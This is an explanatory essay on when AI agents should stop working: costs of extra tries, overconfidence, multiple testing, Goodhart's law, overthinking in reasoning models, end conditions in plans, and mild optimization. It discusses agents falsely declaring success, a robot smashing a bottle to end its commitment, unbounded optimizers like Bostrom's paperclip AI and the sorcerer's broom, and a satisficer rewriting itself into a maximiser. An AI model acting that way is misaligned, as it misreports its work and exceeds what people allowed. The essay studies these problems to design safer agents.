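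Now suppose that someone has to read each version to judge it, and that each reading takes 0.02 worth of their time. If the operator counts only the agent's cost of 0.000002 and leaves out the external cost of the reader's time, the formula still gives about 500 tries. Reading them all would cost 500 × 0.02 = 10, while even a perfect advertisement is worth only 1. If the operator counts both costs, c becomes 0.020002, the threshold returns to 0.8 and the search ends after about five tries.

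People's time can be the largest part of the total cost. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) estimated how long users wait for a model's output and valued that time at the average US wage, $33.54 an hour. For one model working on command-line tasks, waiting made up more than 80 per cent of the full cost at every setting they compared. The calculation assumes that users do nothing useful while waiting, which is probably too pessimistic for people who leave agents running during meetings.

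The advertisement example also assumes that the agent knows the range of possible values before it starts. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) covers the more realistic case in which it doesn't. The paper treats each answer from a language model as a box that costs something to open and contains an unknown prize. In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when to stop opening such boxes if the odds of each prize are known. The paper's method instead makes an optimistic estimate of the stopping threshold from the answers so far, and stops once the best answer exceeds it. On two sets of prompts, it did as well as generating a fixed number of answers and choosing the best, with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers on average. *BEACON* (2025) describes a similar method that generates more answers when the quality of further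 answers is more uncertain.

In both methods, a program outside the model does the calculation. Models may not calculate this well by themselves. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that even small models could weigh cost against uncertainty in a simple version of the box problem. In two more realistic tasks, however, it reports that models struggled to reason about costs unless they had help.

### When there is other work to do

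A worker with several jobs has another reason to stop working on one, because continuing delays the rest. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave a patch of food that yields less the longer it stays, such as a bush where a bird finds fewer and fewer berries. According to his marginal value theorem, the animal should leave when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate for the whole habitat, including the time spent travelling between patches.

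To see why, suppose a clerk has a pile of supplier lists from different departments. Each new list takes an hour to prepare. After t hours of searching, the clerk has found 60√t phone numbers on it, so the easy ones come first. If the clerk leaves each list after an hour, that makes 60 numbers in two hours, or 30 an hour. Staying for four hours gives 120 numbers in five hours, or 24 an hour, and leaving after 15 minutes also gives 24. One hour is best, and at that point the clerk is finding numbers at a rate of exactly 30 an hour, the same as the average. In general, if preparation takes T hours and the work has produced g(t) after t hours, the average rate g(t)/(T + t) is highest when

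g′(t) = g(t)/(T + t)

where g′(t) is the current rate. If preparation took four hours instead of one, the clerk should stay for four.

When R. A. Cowie tested the theorem on great tits in 1977, the birds stayed longer in each patch when the patches were farther apart, as the theorem predicts. The exact times have been harder to predict, and in another experiment guinea pigs and armadillos exploited each patch further than predicted. In Kurzban's account, fatigue is a sign of opportunity cost, and people make much the same comparison by feel.

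The clerk leaves after an hour because nobody can search two lists at once. But an operator can copy an agent, start the copy on the next list and leave the original where it is. Staying no longer means giving up numbers on the next list, so the threshold for leaving falls from 30 numbers an hour to the rate that covers the agent's running cost. If a number is worth $1 and a copy costs $3 an hour to run, each copy should stay until it finds only three numbers an hour, which in this example takes 100 hours. If running a copy cost nothing, it should never leave, because the total found, 60√t, never stops growing.

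The 100 hours yield 600 numbers for about $300, which is a good deal for the firm if that is the whole cost. The calculation fails when the copies share something scarce that their running cost doesn't include, such as a fixed monthly budget, a provider's capacity or the one employee who checks the results. An hour of that employee's time has other uses, so Charnov's comparison applies to it again. Someone who can see all the lists has to make that comparison, because an agent working on only one list can't.

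### Thinking as an action

The steps discussed so far do something outside the agent, such as a search. But an agent can also spend steps thinking, and these have costs too. Russell and Wefald set out a theory of how to weigh these costs around 1991. In their definition, as summarised in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision that follows, minus the cost of computing. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987, online 2013), Horvitz also weighs the benefit of further computation against the cost of acting on a partial result.

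Further thinking is only worth something if it might change what the agent does. Suppose an agent has two candidate phone numbers for a supplier and thinks the first is 70 per cent likely to be right. Choosing the correct number is worth $1. If the agent thinks the matter through once more and follows the result, it will be right 80 per cent of the time instead of 70, so the extra thought is worth 10 cents.

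If the agent is already 90 per cent sure of the first number, the same thought isn't worth even a hundredth of a cent, because it can't change the agent's answer. Even when the thought points to the second number, the first remains more likely (by 18 per cent to 8).

This example also shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead will sometimes stop too early. Suppose the agent could do two such checks whose errors are unrelated. If both pointed to the second number, the agent should switch to it, and an agent that switched only in that case would be right 92.8 per cent of the time. The pair is worth 2.8 cents, although the first check on its own is worth nothing.

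*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald thought it intractable to consider every possible sequence of thoughts. Researchers therefore mostly use estimates that look one step ahead, and these have outperformed planning with no such estimate. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models.

### What the agent has to estimate

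To use any of these rules, an agent or its operator has to estimate how likely the next step is to improve the result, how much the improvement would be worth, and how much the step would burden everyone involved. The likelihood is usually the hardest to estimate, and the estimate should change as evidence comes in.

Suppose an agent is searching for one of the 12 supplier numbers that the office worker never found. There is a 50 per cent chance that the number is listed anywhere, and if it is, each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 25 per cent chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the number is listed, so the chance that the next search succeeds falls to 17 per cent after one failure, 5.6 per cent after three and 0.8 per cent after six. If the number is worth $1 and each search costs a cent, the agent should give up after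 six failures. If each search costs a hundredth of a cent, it should give up after 13. In this example, searches that are a hundred times cheaper justify only about twice as many attempts, because the chance of success falls with each failure.

An overconfident agent searches for longer. If it starts out 99 per cent sure that the number is listed, it will give up on one-cent searches after 13 failures instead of six, which costs an extra seven cents. An agent that ignores its failures still gives the next search a 25 per cent chance of success after 400 of them, so by its own estimate it should never stop. For someone choosing an agent for this kind of work, whether it revises its estimates may matter more than how optimistic it is at the start.

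Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents before, during and after a task how likely they were to succeed. Some agents predicted a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. If an attempt costs $1 and success is worth $2, such an agent would calculate an expected value of $1.54 and decide to try, when the true expected value is 44 cents, less than the cost of the attempt. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents overestimated their scores on average, and that reasoning made almost no difference to this.

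Agents seem to revise their forecasts, but not by enough. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models began tasks expecting almost complete success and lowered their predictions as they worked, but even at the end they overestimated how much they had completed. Their judgements of current progress became less reliable in the later stages, when an agent has to check both whether its latest action worked and whether its earlier results still hold.

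Optimism can also make an agent stop too early. An agent that overrates its chances of future success will keep trying, but one that overrates what it has already done may declare the job finished. These experiments measured forecasts, not how long agents kept working as a result, so the effect on running time is a deduction from the rule.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that at every step an agent should report the probability that the whole task will end in success, given everything that has happened so far. This helps identify hopeless work, but even a perfect forecast would not be enough to decide when to stop, because a high probability of success isn't in itself a reason to continue. If a report is 90 per cent likely to be acceptable now and 91 per cent likely after another hour, the extra hour adds only one percentage point.

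### Free tries can mislead

In the examples so far, an unnecessary try could only waste resources. But a try can also produce a false result. If tries take fewer resources, or none, the agent may make more of them, and the additional false results can leave the operator worse off.

Suppose an agent looking for the causes of late deliveries tests whether lateness is related to a supplier's size, then to its country, then to the day of the order, and so on. Researchers commonly accept a finding if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. By that standard, if nothing is related to lateness, each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, an apparent relationship that is due to chance. The chance that 20 independent tests produce no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 64 per cent. With 100 tests, it is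 over 99 per cent.

Few people ran 20 analyses on a whim when each took a statistician an afternoon, but an agent can run them in minutes. If it is told to keep testing until it finds a statistically significant result, it will eventually find one even in data with no real effect, after 20 tests on average at the 5% threshold. The instruction is a poor stopping rule, though it looks sensible, because in such data it ends the search as soon as chance produces a convincing error.

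Holding each of the 20 tests to a standard of 0.25 per cent instead of 5 corrects for this by bringing the chance of any false positive back down to about 5 per cent. If the tests overlap, for instance because large suppliers are mostly in one country, that chance was somewhat lower to begin with and the correction is stricter than necessary. The correction depends on how many tests were run, so a reader can't apply it if the agent reports only the one that worked.

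The advertisements have the same problem if the reader's scores contain random error. If all the versions are equally good, the highest of five scores will overstate the true value by about 1.2 times the typical size of the error, and the highest of 500 by about three times. More tries would then raise the winning score without producing a better advertisement.

### Stopping early when the measure is imperfect

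Taking more measurements reduces random error, but it does not fix a measure that leaves out something important, such as one that counts clicks on an advertisement when the firm wants sales. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as a grid on which a program moves from square to square. In reinforcement learning, a program learns behaviour that earns a high numerical reward. The researchers gave each world a true reward and several imperfect substitutes for it, trained programs on the substitutes with increasing intensity, and tracked the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. That percentage depends on the worlds and rewards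 they chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real projects go wrong.

Their explanation is geometric. A reward can be treated as a direction in which behaviour should change, and the angle between the substitute and the true reward shows how far they disagree. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, moving in the substitute's direction increases both at first. Eventually the program reaches the limits of what is possible in that world and has to move along the boundary. This still increases the substitute, though more slowly, and may reduce the true reward.

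This slowdown provides a stopping rule. If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the substitute's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate. For an angle of 30 degrees, that threshold is half the maximum rate. Charnov's animal also leaves when a rate falls to a threshold, but it leaves because there is better food elsewhere. Training should stop even if it is free and there is nothing else to do, because when the substitute rises this slowly, the true reward could be falling.

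The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment. But it stops when any possible true reward within the angle might begin to fall, even though most would have kept rising. The loss averaged between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of world. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle, and if the true angle is larger than that, stopping early may not help at all. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by occasionally evaluating the true goal directly, such as through expert judgement, even if this is too expensive to do all the time. A firm that optimises for clicks could similarly check sales every so often, although it probably couldn't turn the result into an exact angle.

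### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and longer working generally helps them with hard problems. Since 2025, though, several groups have found conditions in which longer working makes the models' answers worse.

The clearest examples of longer reasoning lowering accuracy come from questions designed to distract models. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, say, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities or code, and asked how many fruits they had. The answer was always two. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy on the version with probabilities fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as its reasoning grew longer. The models tended to notice the simple answer and then return to the distractions.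 OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, and the researchers saw no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

Ordinary questions can cause a milder form of the problem. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models at every stage of their reasoning, mostly on questions about images, and made them answer immediately. Models often had the right answer early and then reasoned their way to a wrong one. Stopping each time at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average, but this is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer. Simple ways of stopping earlier shortened the reasoning but did not prevent these reversals.

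Part of that gain could be luck. A model that guessed afresh among four options at 20 stopping points would almost certainly be right at least once, just as 20 analyses usually turn up something by chance. But Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost a correct answer on 24 per cent of questions with free-form answers, where lucky guesses are less likely, and on only 11 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

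A larger experiment has a similar difficulty. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six fairly small open models 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming, and sampled 16 answers at each stopping point. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and final accuracy was 9.03 points below that peak. But if a model's true accuracy is 70 per cent, an estimate based on 16 answers is typically off by about 11 points. The highest of 30 or so such estimates will tend to be too high, so some of the nine-point fall probably isn't real. Their finding that most of the later steps changed nothing is safer to rely on.

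Guan and colleagues also calculated how much reasoning an ideal stopping rule could save. A rule that chose the best stopping point for each run would match the accuracy of full reasoning with 14.2 per cent of the usual tokens, or 35 per cent if it had to use one cap per question. Both figures assume the results are known in advance, and the published methods the team tested fell short of the ideal.

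One explanation for such declines is that every step of reasoning can introduce an error, and errors accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) summarises work by Wu and colleagues in which accuracy rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. The best length was shorter for more capable models. The paper also cites the opposite problem, in which models switch away from a promising approach too soon. A long answer may therefore contain several short attempts, in which case the model needed to spend longer on one of them.

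Newer models have effort settings, which let the user choose roughly how much a model thinks. The evidence of harm from more thinking is weaker for these settings. Sun and colleagues compared the settings of eight models. When they raised OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. In repeated runs of another test, such failures occurred about as often as chance would predict, so higher effort may not have made any particular task harder. Higher effort did reliably cost more. On programming tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high.

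In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the scores of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models rose steeply with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the default result of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only at its top settings, where it wrote 14 to 23 times as many tokens. The length at which more reasoning stops helping therefore differs between models, even those released within months of each other.

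The cost of each additional success can be calculated. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a test with 180 tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 35.0 per cent of them at low effort and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort, while the average cost per task rose from $10.47 to $19.21. Each success at low effort cost about $30, but each additional success at maximum effort cost about $56 ($8.74 divided by 0.156). Maximum effort is worth choosing over low effort if a completed task is worth more than about $56. Someone who looked only at the average cost per success at maximum effort, about $38, would choose it too often. The number of extra tokens needed per percentage point gained also rose, from about 6,400 between low and medium effort to about 17,200 between high and maximum. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, found similar diminishing returns in every model family they examined that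 offered several effort levels.

An operator who can check an agent's results can start each task at the lowest effort setting and repeat it at the highest only if the first attempt fails. Sun and colleagues tested this using an outside check. On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 88.6 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 83.0 per cent when it always used the highest effort, and the cost was 17.4 per cent lower. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the fixed setting doesn't allow a second attempt at failed tasks. The method also depends on a check that can recognise failure. Models that had to choose their own effort level from the task description alone did no better overall than a random choice.

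## Writing an end condition into a plan

An end condition is the part of a plan that defines what counts as finished, failed or no longer wanted. For example, an operator who wants to repeat only the failed attempts must first decide what counts as failure. Planners (programs that work out a sequence of actions leading to a goal) have needed similar decisions since at least the early 1970s, because they can't start until someone has described the goal.

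### Four ways for a plan to end

Most plans end with a goal test, which checks whether the world has reached a state that counts as done. In the university lecture *Beliefs, Desires and Intentions*, Payne (2017) explains this with STRIPS, a planner from 1971, and a toy world of three blocks and a robot arm. In STRIPS, a goal is a list of facts, such as "all three blocks are on the table and the arm is empty". A plan is correct if the robot can carry out each action when its turn comes and every fact on the list is true at the end, however long that takes.

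A plan can also have a fixed horizon, meaning it ends after a set number of steps or at a set time, as in "Watch this price until Friday." A fixed horizon guarantees that the plan ends, but reaching it doesn't show whether the work succeeded.

Sometimes a planner can prove that no plan exists. Three blocks and an arm have only 22 possible states, so a planner asked to put block A on top of B and B on top of A can check every state it can reach and then stop. Ten blocks have about 105 million states, which a computer can still manage. But nobody can list all the states of the web, so an agent looking for a phone number can hardly ever prove that it is unobtainable. Usually the agent runs out of time, money or ideas first. It should report whether it failed to find a way or proved that none exists, because a bigger budget might help only in the first case.

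The test should also check the result rather than the steps, because an agent that only ticks off planned steps can keep working after its goal has been met. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) describes an agent that needs a museum ticket by a certain time and plans to buy one. Before it does, the museum announces that tickets are free that day. The agent's rules count this as having a ticket, so it deletes both the goal and the plan without paying for one.

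### Goals with no natural end

An achievement goal, such as "send the report", describes something that isn't true yet, and the work is finished once it is. A maintenance goal, such as "keep the server running", describes something that has to stay true. A goal test alone never ends work on a maintenance goal, because a server that is running today still has to be running tomorrow.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, include an axiom that an agent eventually gives up every intention. They note that this applies to maintenance goals too, and that anyone who objects could restrict the axiom. The axiom guarantees an end but does not specify when, so in a real system somebody has to set a date.

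The date can be an expiry date, when the work ends unless someone renews it, or a review date, when the work continues but a person has to look at it. The choice depends on whether it would be worse for the work to stop too early or run too long. Servers rented for a one-week trial should have an expiry date, because people forget to turn them off. A server that handles a clinic's appointments should have a review date, so that it doesn't go down when the person who would renew it is on holiday.

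A maintenance goal, such as keeping a server running, also produces achievement goals. Each time the server goes down, the agent has to restart it, and the restart can fail. Without a separate end condition for the repair, such as "after three failed restarts, call the person on duty", an agent could spend all night restarting a server whose disk is full.

### When an agent may give up

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, tried to state exactly when an agent may drop a goal. They called the result a persistent goal. As Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out the definition, an agent has a persistent goal p if

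- it believes that p is false now,
- it has chosen that p should become true later, and
- it won't abandon this choice before it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.

"Believes" is a technical term here for what the agent takes to be true, and it can be wrong.

Cohen and Levesque tell a story, which Payne quotes, about a household robot called Willie. The first version agrees to fetch a beer but then decides to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and the second version brings the beer even though its owner has said "Never mind". The third version picks up the owner's last beer and deliberately smashes the bottle. It explains that a commitment ends when it is fulfilled or becomes impossible, and that smashing the bottle made this one impossible.

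A relativized persistent goal addresses the problem of the second Willie by adding a condition q, usually the reason for having the goal, and letting the agent drop the goal when q no longer holds. *Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a dialogue system that uses such goals and can book vaccination appointments. The system's goal of making an appointment depends on the user wanting one. If the user changes their mind, the system can drop the goal and every part of the plan that depends on it.

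In the 1990 theory, the agent had to believe that the reason was false, whereas in Eva it is enough that the agent no longer believes it. Suppose an agent hears that a customer may have cancelled and cannot find out whether they did. It would have to carry on under the 1990 condition but could stop under Eva's. If the work costs money or bothers people, Eva's condition seems the better default.

Neither version forces the agent to stop when the reason for its goal no longer holds. Success and impossibility end a persistent goal by definition, since an agent can't be trying to bring about something it believes is already true or never will be. But an agent can consistently pursue a goal that nobody needs any more. An instruction should therefore say "stop if the order is cancelled" rather than "you may stop if the order is cancelled".

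*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) objects that Cohen and Levesque don't analyse these other reasons for giving up a goal. The objection is fair, because q can be almost anything, and whoever writes the instruction has to choose it. Adding q doesn't fix the third Willie either, since the owner still wanted the beer. Impossibility should count as an acceptable ending only if the agent didn't cause it. An agent that guesses passwords until the account locks has failed, even though the job is now impossible.

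### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

Rao and Georgeff describe three commitment strategies. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes that success is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded or until it no longer has the goal.

Suppose an agent has to find a phone number for a supplier called Harlow, so that the accounts department can chase a refund.

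| What the agent learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harlow's number | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Harlow has closed and has no phone | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| The refund has arrived, and accounts has withdrawn the request | Continues | Continues | Stops |

The open-minded agent stops in the second case because Rao and Georgeff don't let an agent have a goal it believes is unachievable. In the third case, it stops only if the news reaches it and changes its goals. If the accounts department tells nobody about the refund, all three agents keep searching.

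*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes GOAL, a programming language for agents. Its default is blind commitment, which means an agent drops a goal only when it believes it has achieved it. To make an agent drop a goal for any other reason, the programmer has to write an explicit "drop" action.

Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blind agent always ends up believing it has succeeded. A blind agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded, and one of their axioms requires it to give up every intention eventually. It is certain to have succeeded only if its beliefs are always true. This is a result in logic, not a finding about language models. Still, an instruction that accepts success as the only ending could plausibly push a model towards claiming success, so it is worth stating in the instruction that reporting failure is acceptable.

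The problem with open-mindedness is that its definition doesn't restrict what may change the agent's goals, so the agent can simply change its mind, as the first Willie did. An operator will usually want only certain people or stated events to be able to cancel the goal.

Small coding errors can reverse these strategies. Payne's single-minded agent is supposed to work until its plan is empty, its goal has succeeded or its goal has become impossible. But the line of code on the slide lacks an opening bracket after "not", so taken literally, it would keep the agent looping because the goal had succeeded.

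### How often to reconsider

An agent that never rechecks its goal won't notice when the goal stops making sense, but every check takes time away from the work. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this trade-off in 1991 in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent scores points by filling them before they disappear. According to Payne's summary, they compared bold agents, which never paused to reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every action. They also varied how fast the world changed.

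The bold agents did better in a slowly changing world, because the cautious ones spent their time re-examining plans that were still good. The cautious agents could do better when the world changed quickly, since they noticed when a goal could no longer be achieved and took up new opportunities. This advantage shrank when planning took longer.

Most real agents should probably be somewhere between the two, and a rough calculation shows where. Suppose an agent checks every n steps whether its work is still wanted. Each check costs c, each wasted step costs s, and at each step there is a small probability q that the purpose lapses. Checking costs c/n per step. After a lapse the agent carries on for about n/2 steps before it notices, which adds an expected qsn/2 per step. The sum of these is lowest when

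n = √(2c/(qs))

If a check costs 10 cents, a step costs 1 cent and the purpose lapses once in 2,000 steps on average, the agent should check every 200 steps. If lapses are four times as common, it should check every 100. It should also check every 100 if lapses stay at the original rate but each step takes another 3 cents' worth of somebody else's time. As in Tileworld, the agent should check more often when things change faster and less often when checks cost more.

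To reduce the work of checking, Payne also describes using a small test to decide whether a full reconsideration is worthwhile. Ideally, the test triggers a reconsideration exactly when it would change the agent's decision. This helps only if the test takes much less effort than the reconsideration, which is often true for office tasks. Looking up whether a customer's request is still open costs almost nothing, so an agent could do it at every step. Having the model reread its whole record and plan again might cost a dollar, so the agent should do that less often.

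### A probability of ending in each state

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) provides a more general way to write an end condition. In its reinforcement learning framework, an option is a course of action that can last for many steps. It consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy that chooses each action, and a termination function β. After each action, the option ends with probability β(s), where s is the new state.

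For an option called "open the door", β could be 0 while the door is shut and 1 once it is open. In another of their examples, a robot has to dock with its battery charger, and β is 1 if the robot has docked or if the charger is out of sight. The same function can therefore end a plan when it has succeeded or when the conditions it relied on no longer hold.

The probability of ending at each step can also be set between 0 and 1, but this doesn't cap how long an option runs. An option with a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step lasts 100 steps on average, but has about a 5 per cent chance of still running after 300.

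A termination function β that depends only on the current state can't time out, because the state may look the same after 400 failed searches as after one. In a spreadsheet, for example, the supplier's cell may still be blank. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow β to depend on everything that has happened since the option began. An AI agent's program should keep the count of failed attempts outside the record, since a summary of the record may omit it.

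Sutton and colleagues also show that abandoning an option before it would normally end can improve results. At each step, the program compares the expected value of continuing with the expected value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. They prove that this never lowers the overall expected value, and raises it if there is any chance of reaching a state where the program switches. In one example, a program crossed a space using seven controllers, each of which headed straight for a different landmark. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark and 474 when it switched early, compared with 425 for the best possible route.

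These comparisons took almost no extra work because planning had already produced the values. An agent that must plan again to make the comparison has to repeat that work each time, like the cautious agents in Tileworld. The proof also relies on accurate values, which an overconfident agent doesn't have.

### Rewriting "keep improving this report"

By these standards, "keep improving this report" is a bad instruction. "Keep" makes it a maintenance goal with no expiry date. "Improving" gives a direction rather than an end state, so no draft can ever pass, and more effort always counts as doing better. The instruction also gives no reason for the work, so the agent can't tell when that reason no longer applies.

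Suppose the report is about late deliveries, and Priya, a purchasing manager, needs it for a Thursday morning meeting that will decide whether to drop any of three suppliers. The instruction could begin "Revise this report so that Thursday's meeting can decide which of the three suppliers to keep", and then list the ways the work could end.

| Outcome | Condition | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
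| Success | The report gives each supplier's late deliveries for the past 12 months, every figure matches the delivery log, and it is at most four pages long | Sends it to Priya and stops |
| Failure | The agent has made three revisions, or it is 5 pm on Wednesday, and the report still doesn't meet the success condition | Sends the best draft with a list of its faults and stops |
| Impossibility | The report needs data that don't exist or that the agent may not see, and the agent didn't cause this | Says what is missing and where it looked, and stops |
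| Lapse of purpose | Priya withdraws the request, or the meeting has been cancelled or has already decided | Saves the draft, sends nothing and stops |
| Referral to a person | Two sources disagree about a figure that could change the decision, or the agent can't tell whether the meeting is still on | Asks Priya one question and waits until 5 pm on Wednesday at the latest, then sends the draft with the question marked as open and stops |

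Before every revision, the agent should first check whether the work is still needed, because the other conditions don't matter if it isn't. It should then check for success before failure, since the third revision might pass. The referral needs its own deadline, or the agent could wait indefinitely or keep sending Priya reminders.

The success condition requires what *Defining a Solution*, a section of an AI textbook, calls a satisficing solution, one that is good enough by a stated description. The textbook warns that a program can't fill the gaps in such a description arbitrarily. If someone asks for all resorts with unsanitary food practices, a list of every resort would include them all, but the person wouldn't want that list. Similarly, an agent could include every late delivery by pasting in the entire log, so the condition has a page limit.

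The table still leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose the log has no entries for December because the warehouse was changing its software. The 12-month condition, read strictly, is then impossible to meet, although 11 months would probably be enough for the meeting. The textbook's distinction between two error rates is useful here, because leaving out a correct figure and including a wrong one can have very different consequences. A wrong figure might lose a supplier its contract, so it makes sense to be strict about accuracy and more relaxed about a missing month. Priya could write that into the instruction if she thought of it beforehand.

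The limit of three revisions is also a guess about how quickly the drafts will stop getting better. No condition in the table covers whether the report is clear. Priya could add "a manager who hasn't seen the data can follow it", but someone would then have to judge whether that is true, and the model may not be able to do so reliably.

Some cases don't clearly fit any row. If the meeting moves to the following week, the work still has a purpose, but the instruction doesn't say whether the Wednesday deadline moves too. Most people would assume it does. An agent could assume the same, but a week is enough extra work that it should probably ask.

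## Choosing goals that can be finished

The success condition for Priya's report, that every figure must match the delivery log, looks easy to meet. Suppose the agent compares each figure with the log and finds no differences. It may have misread a line, so a second comparison would make it slightly more certain, and a third would add a little more. Most people would stop after one or two comparisons, but the condition doesn't include a required level of certainty, so some kinds of agent would never have a reason to stop.

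### Certainty never reaches 100 per cent

*Mild optimization*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), uses the example of an agent that has to paint one car pink. The agent's utility, or score, is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, so the goal looks finite.

But the agent can't be sure how things will turn out, so it maximises its expected (average) utility. When utility can only be 0 or 1, expected utility is the probability that a car is pink. A plan with a 99.99 per cent chance of success therefore beats one with 99.9 per cent, however much more work it takes. The agent might repaint the car, buy a second camera to look at it, guard the garage, or paint other cars in case something is wrong with the first.

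The probability never reaches 1, because cameras fail and memories can be wrong. As long as another action would reduce the remaining doubt, the agent has a reason to take it.

Nick Bostrom made this argument about paperclips in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI told to make as many paperclips as possible has no reason to stop. Bostrom argued that an AI told to make at least a million would also keep making more, because it could never completely rule out having made too few. If the goal were exactly a million, it could keep recounting the paperclips and inspecting each one for defects.

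Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* applies the argument to the enchanted broom in Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Mickey Mouse orders the broom to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. In Arbital's example, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock. This goal concerns only one cauldron and has a deadline and a maximum score. The broom still gains from pouring in another bucket, because it might be wrong about how full the cauldron is. The deadline doesn't limit how much water the broom can fetch before one o'clock.

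The argument assumes that the agent ranks its plans by expected score, that it always takes the highest-ranked plan, and that effort doesn't lower the score. Changing any of these assumptions may remove the agent's reason to continue, and most of the remedies researchers have proposed change one of them.

### What counts as a task

Arbital defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. A goal isn't a task if there is a series of plans that each take more effort than the last and count as better. "Maximise the probability that the cauldron is full" fails this test, but "Carry out a plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron" passes, because a plan with a 99 per cent chance doesn't count as better.

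To check whether a task can be finished, someone writing an instruction can ask whether twice the effort would count as doing the job better. It would for "make sure the report has no errors", but not for "compare each figure with the log once, correct any that differ, and stop".

The definition applies to every subprocess as well as to the main goal. Arbital's example is a part of an AI that tries to improve memory efficiency "as far as possible". In Priya's case, the report might have a clear end condition while one step in the plan is to find everything ever published about the three suppliers. If the agent checks the main condition only between steps, it may never reach the check, so each step needs its own limit, as the server repairs did.

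A goal can also pass this test and still allow far too much effort. People usually want an agent that paints one car and then stops because it isn't trying that hard, which Arbital calls mild optimization. Mild optimization differs from low impact, which means changing little else in the world. An agent could try extremely hard to find strange ways to reduce its impact by another tiny fraction.

### Accepting what is good enough

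A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan that meets a threshold. If the threshold is a 95 per cent chance of success, the broom can fill the cauldron, conclude that the chance is high enough, and stop. But flooding the workshop also gives at least a 95 per cent chance of a full cauldron. The broom can therefore choose the restrained plan but doesn't have to, because both plans meet the threshold.

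A threshold on the expected total can also permit extreme gambles. Suppose an agent needs an expected total of at least nine paperclips. A gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected total of ten, so it meets the threshold, although it will almost certainly produce none. Requiring a minimum probability of success instead avoids this problem.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself may become a maximiser. Whatever the goal, a maximiser should achieve at least as high an expected score as a satisficer with the same abilities. A satisficer can therefore pass its threshold by becoming a maximiser, which may be simpler than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their programming rules out this change.

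One reader of Armstrong's post objected that a satisficer already sure of passing its threshold has no reason to change. That is right, but it also has no reason to avoid changing. In most cases, then, the argument shows only that a satisficer would be indifferent to changing, so the post's title is a little too strong.

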